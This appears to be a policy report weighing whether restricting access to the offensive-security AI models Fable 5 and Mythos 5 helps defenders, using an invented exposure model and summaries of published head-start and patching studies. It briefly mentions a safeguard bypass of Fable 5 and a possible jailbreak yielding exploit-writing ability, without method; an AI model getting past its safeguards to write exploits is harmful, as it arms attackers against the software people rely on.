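Restricting a model helps defenders overall if it delays attackers for nearly as long as it delays the defenders without access, and if the defenders who keep access fix a large share of the flaws during the delay. Critics of the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made two claims about the models that seem to conflict.

### Can the best models also be replaceable?

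The June open letter called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" and also said that defenders had lost "the best models". Both can be true if the best model is only slightly better than the next one, but then neither attackers nor defenders lose much without it.

The best reply is that attackers and defenders lost different things. If weaker public models could do everything that Amazon's bypass got from Fable 5, as Anthropic says, closing the bypass took almost nothing away from attackers. But the order removed every function of both models for every customer, so defenders lost patch writing and log analysis along with the disputed function.

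Even this loss was probably small for ordinary users of Fable 5, who had had only three days to start relying on it. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) that Fable had looked very promising for automating security operations. But the older Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Fable 5 in the July test of log investigation. The reply is stronger for Mythos 5, which vetted defenders used for work that public models did less well.

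### What could Mythos 5 do that Fable 5 couldn't?

Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept for a flaw, but only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn one into a fully autonomous attack chain. In the photo viewer with the missing caption check, Fable 5 might make the image that crashes the program, while Mythos 5 could then take control of the computer and use it to reach other machines.

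Stamos told Hendrix that a Mythos user can give the model the whole of Firefox, leave it searching for hours, and then ask for working exploits for the flaws it finds. This is expensive, and he said that the security company Palo Alto Networks had spent about a million dollars running Mythos on its own code. He called Mythos "probably the best model for bug finding", but thought the more important change had come in 2025, when models such as Opus 4.5 overtook nearly all human bug hunters. He thought Mythos was especially good at writing exploits. In a passage quoted in noze's *Fable 5 redeployed*, Anthropic similarly says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, while Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities".

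If Stamos is right, the letter's two claims are fairly consistent, because the model the public lost was easy to replace for security work, while the one vetted defenders lost was hard to replace for exploits. The order is also harder to defend for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because attackers had no authorised access to Mythos 5. Taking it from vetted defenders could stop only an attacker who had got in through a partner or a stolen account, though the White House did suspect this had happened.

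The distinction depends on Fable 5's safeguards. Stamos said Anthropic retrained Fable to refuse offensive work, but even if it did, the model probably still has much of the exploit-writing skill. A jailbreak that got past all the safeguards could give an attacker something close to Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that Amazon's bypass did that, but on 12 June officials had to judge quickly how likely a worse one was.

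Stamos also overstated how freely other models would do this work. He said GPT-5.5 "won't refuse you at all", but in OpenAI's example from May, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the web toolkit React.

Stamos would replace the order with written rules that apply only to a model's ability to build complete, working exploit chains. The gap between closed and open-weight models was widest on this ability in the summer's tests, so restricting it had the best chance of denying attackers a capability they couldn't get from open-weight models. He expects the gap to close within a year.

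### A simple model of exposure

The numbers in this example are invented for this report. Suppose a new AI model can find a fixed stock of flaws. Defenders who have the model find and patch flaws at a continuous rate r of 0.2 a month, so about 82% of the flaws in their software remain after one month and 30% after six. Vetted defenders are responsible for software that contains a share f of the flaws, set here at 0.4. The other 60% are in software whose defenders don't qualify for early access.

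Exposure is the number of unpatched flaws added up over the time that attackers can look for them. The unit here is the whole stock of flaws left unpatched for one month, so if the stock is 1,000 flaws, an exposure of 5.0 is equivalent to all 1,000 staying open to attackers for five months. T is the attackers' delay and D is the delay for unvetted defenders. Every delay in the table is six months.

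| What happens | Formula | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 1/r | 5.0 |
| Vetted defenders start now, everyone else waits | [(1−f) + f·e^(−rT)]/r | 3.6 |
| Attackers and vetted defenders start now, other defenders wait | 1/r + (1−f)D | 8.6 |
| Attackers start now, all defenders wait | 1/r + D | 11.0 |
| Everyone waits | 1/r | 5.0, but six months later |

With open release, defenders start patching on the day attackers start searching, and the average flaw stays open for five months.

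Restricting a model helps defenders most when vetted defenders get access and the restriction delays attackers. With a six-month head start, vetted defenders fix about 70% of the flaws they look after, or 28% of all flaws. That leaves attackers with 72% of the flaws and reduces exposure from 5.0 to 3.6. Each additional month would help less, and even an endless head start couldn't reduce exposure below 3.0, because nobody is using the model to fix the 60% of flaws that vetted defenders don't look after.

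If attackers already have an equivalent model, the same access scheme does harm. Vetted defenders do as well as they would under open release, but the other 60% of the flaws stay open for six extra months, which adds 3.6 to exposure. If no defender has the model, all the flaws stay open for the extra six months and exposure reaches 11.0. The June order would have had this effect if attackers could already do everything that Mythos 5 could.

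A ban that delays attackers and defenders equally could help defenders if they used the time to prepare to patch faster, but the delay alone gives them no advantage.

Most real restrictions delay attackers for some of the time that they delay unvetted defenders. If the attackers' delay T is shorter than the defenders' delay D, exposure is f·e^(−rT)/r + (1−f)(D − T + 1/r). With unvetted defenders waiting six months, this gives:

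| Attackers' delay | Exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 |
| 2 months | 6.7 |
| 4 months | 5.1 |
| 5 months | 4.3 |
| 6 months | 3.6 |

For defenders, the restriction is as good as open release when it delays attackers by about 4.1 months. This threshold depends heavily on how much software the vetted defenders cover. The delay would need to be only 1.3 months if they covered 80% of the flaws, but 5.6 of the six months if they covered 10%.

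### Which facts decide the result?

Whether a restriction helps defenders depends most on how long attackers have to wait, which varies by attacker and task. AISI's July estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months would put most restrictions close to or above the break-even point. But another company's public model may arrive sooner, as GPT-5.5 did, and open-weight models seem to be further behind on browser exploits. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) similarly argues that restrictions delay specific exploit chains against specific products, but by less than people in the policy debate assume.

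Rich attackers may be able to buy exploits instead of waiting for a model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a report that the exploit broker Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million for Chrome exploits in 2024, which a state agency can pay but a small gang usually can't. Stamos told Axios that China was already using and stockpiling vulnerabilities of this kind. If that is true, restricting a model would delay China very little, but the article gives no evidence for the claim.

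Whether restriction helps also depends on how much of the software that people rely on belongs to the vetted group. A scheme that admits the makers of the main browsers and operating systems could cover a large share of serious flaws with only a few members, but it would miss the software that a regional hospital bought from a small supplier. No one seems to have estimated f for Glasswing or Daybreak.

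A head start also helps less when defenders patch slowly. If they patched at a rate of 0.05 a month instead of 0.2, six months of vetted access would cut exposure by only 10%, compared with 28% in the example. Volunteer maintainers may well be that slow, judging by how few of Anthropic's reports they are known to have patched by November.

Unvetted defenders can still use older models while they wait, and these are often good enough for everyday audits. If attackers have no delay, but older models let unvetted defenders patch at half the usual rate for the six months, exposure would be 6.4 instead of 8.6, which is still worse than open release.

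### What the illustration leaves out

The number of flaws never grows in the example, but programmers write new code every day. Stamos told Hendrix it was an open question whether defenders were using up a finite pool of flaws or better models would keep revealing new ones. If new flaws keep turning up, defenders need to keep an advantage with each new model, not just get a single head start.

The example also weights all flaws equally. One flaw that gives an attacker control of every copy of a browser matters more than hundreds that crash a photo viewer. The figures could therefore understate the benefit of vetted access if the vetted group fixes the worst flaws first.

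Attackers differ in skill too, and exploiting a flaw takes more than finding it. An attacker who gets the model but can't plan an intrusion adds less exposure than the formulas imply. Some flaws also never get a patch, because the manufacturer has closed or the device can't take updates. Giving defenders more time to patch doesn't help with those flaws, so the only protection is to keep the model from attackers or take the device off the network.

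Access in the example is all or nothing, but real filters block some tasks and allow others. A filter that blocks exploit writing but allows code review might delay attackers on the most dangerous work while hardly slowing patching. If so, it would do better than any row of the table.

The example also assumes that attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Katie Moussouris found that they often don't, using a model that predates current AI tools. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that the bugs the two sides found overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. At those rates, defenders could fix hundreds of flaws and eliminate very few of the ones attackers hold. But if both sides search with the same AI model, they may find many more of the same flaws, which would make a head start with that model more valuable.

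### Published models of a head start

Researchers have published several more detailed models. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), an AI laboratory first decides when a defender and an attacker each get its new AI model. The two then race over a few flaws in weekly rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, either directly or by working backwards from the patch, and write an exploit.

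Giving both sides a better model helps the defender very little, because the attacker has fewer steps. When both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's overall result hardly changed. Giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks early was the best policy, and it lowered the frequency to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than how good the models are.

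In the game, as in the exposure model, a real head start beats both open release and a total ban. But the game assumes that there is only one defender, so no defender is left out, and that the attacker can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. Both assumptions favour restriction. In the exposure model, covering every flaw and delaying attackers for the full six months would cut exposure to 1.5.

The success rates in the game are also estimates from GPT-5.1, which played five experts in different security roles. When Landolt and colleagues varied those estimates, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials. This gives some reassurance that errors in the rates would not change the result, but the trials still assumed a single defender and left out the same alternatives.

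Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops both assumptions. The paper is about releasing open-weight models, but one of its four policies is early access for chosen defenders followed by public release. Commey gives the probability that those defenders put protection in place before skilled attackers get a substitute and before the public release:

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers get a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders take an average of two years to deploy protection and attackers take an average of three months to get a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. A longer one would hardly help, because attackers usually get a substitute before defenders deploy protection. With the paper's main illustrative values, in which defenders take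 about five months and attackers about a year, a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time.

Commey also separates skilled attackers, who can find substitutes, from opportunists, who use whatever is easy to get. The exposure model does not account for this difference because it has a single delay for all attackers. A restriction may do nothing to a foreign state that already has an equivalent AI model and still be worthwhile, if keeping the model from thousands of petty criminals prevents more harm than slowing defenders causes.

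Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, lasting control in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions rather than deriving them from data, so these percentages aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, lasting control was best in 32.3% of combinations. It also did much better when misuse by opportunists was high. Commey's disagreement with Landolt and colleagues is therefore mostly about who gets left out and what attackers can find elsewhere, and neither paper has good measurements of those.

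### When repair is the bottleneck

The exposure model combines finding and fixing flaws into one rate, so it can't show what happens when finding outpaces fixing. Several other models examine this problem. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a network of 260 connected systems in which AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, but staff can repair only so many at a time. Once flaws are found faster than staff can repair them, the backlog and the risk of a break-in both grow.

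Faghani then tested two remedies with discovery running at eight times the normal speed. Doubling repair capacity brought the risk score down to 0.66. Segmentation, which limits how easily an intruder can move between systems, brought it to 0.83, and the two together brought it to 0.62. According to the paper's summary, segmentation can do more than faster repair in networks with a few central hubs, but in this test, which used such a network, faster repair lowered the score more.

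In Faghani's model, only flaws that the defenders know about add to the risk, so finding more of them always looks dangerous when repairs fall behind. But an attacker with a comparable AI model could find the same flaws whether or not the defenders had looked, so this result doesn't show that defenders are better off without a strong AI model. An overloaded team does, however, gain little from a better bug finder, as the volunteer maintainers' backlogs suggest.

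Pesoli and colleagues, two of whom work with the security company Bynario and one at the compliance firm Vanta, calculate the cost of an accepted fix by adding up the cost of generating reports, checking them, preparing fixes and reviewing those fixes, then dividing by the number of real flaws. In an invented example, 100 reports cost $10 each to generate and $100 each to check, half describe real flaws, and each real flaw takes $800 of work to fix and review. An accepted fix then costs $1,020. Halving the price of the AI model would save only $10 per fix. A better model whose reports were 90% real would save about $98, but most of the cost would still be people's time.

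Finding flaws can also become the bottleneck. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that attract more attackers the longer they stay open, and warns that attackers can overtake defenders who get better at patching flaws but not at finding them. If that is right, the exposure model understates the harm of making defenders wait, because it counts the sixth month of delay the same as the first. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also finds that the number of open flaws rises sharply when AI speeds up attackers but not defenders, a situation much like the case above in which all defenders wait.

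Speed matters after a break-in as well. According to *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a small loss of defensive speed can greatly reduce the number of attacks a system withstands before one succeeds. A filter that slows incident response could therefore do more harm than the patching figures show. But defenders can also slow an intruder without an AI model, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

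### Does more capability eventually favour defence?

General assessments leave this question open. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that AI might help attackers more than defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls the future balance between them unclear. Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours probably isn't very useful, since the aim is to move it towards defence in either case.

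Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, suggest that whether a restriction helps defenders may depend on how much both sides invest. In their simple models, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, if a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10% of them, attackers have about 9 flaws that defenders have missed. If each side finds 50%, attackers have 25. If each side finds 90%, the number falls back to 9, because defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

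The same restriction could help at one time and hurt at another. If a new model would raise the share of vulnerabilities that both attackers and defenders can find from 10% to 50%, open release is dangerous and a head start for defenders is valuable. If it would raise that share from 50% to 90%, withholding it keeps defenders from finding most of the vulnerabilities attackers already know about. Old, stable software could reach this later, safer stage first, while a product that gets thousands of lines of new code every week might never reach it.
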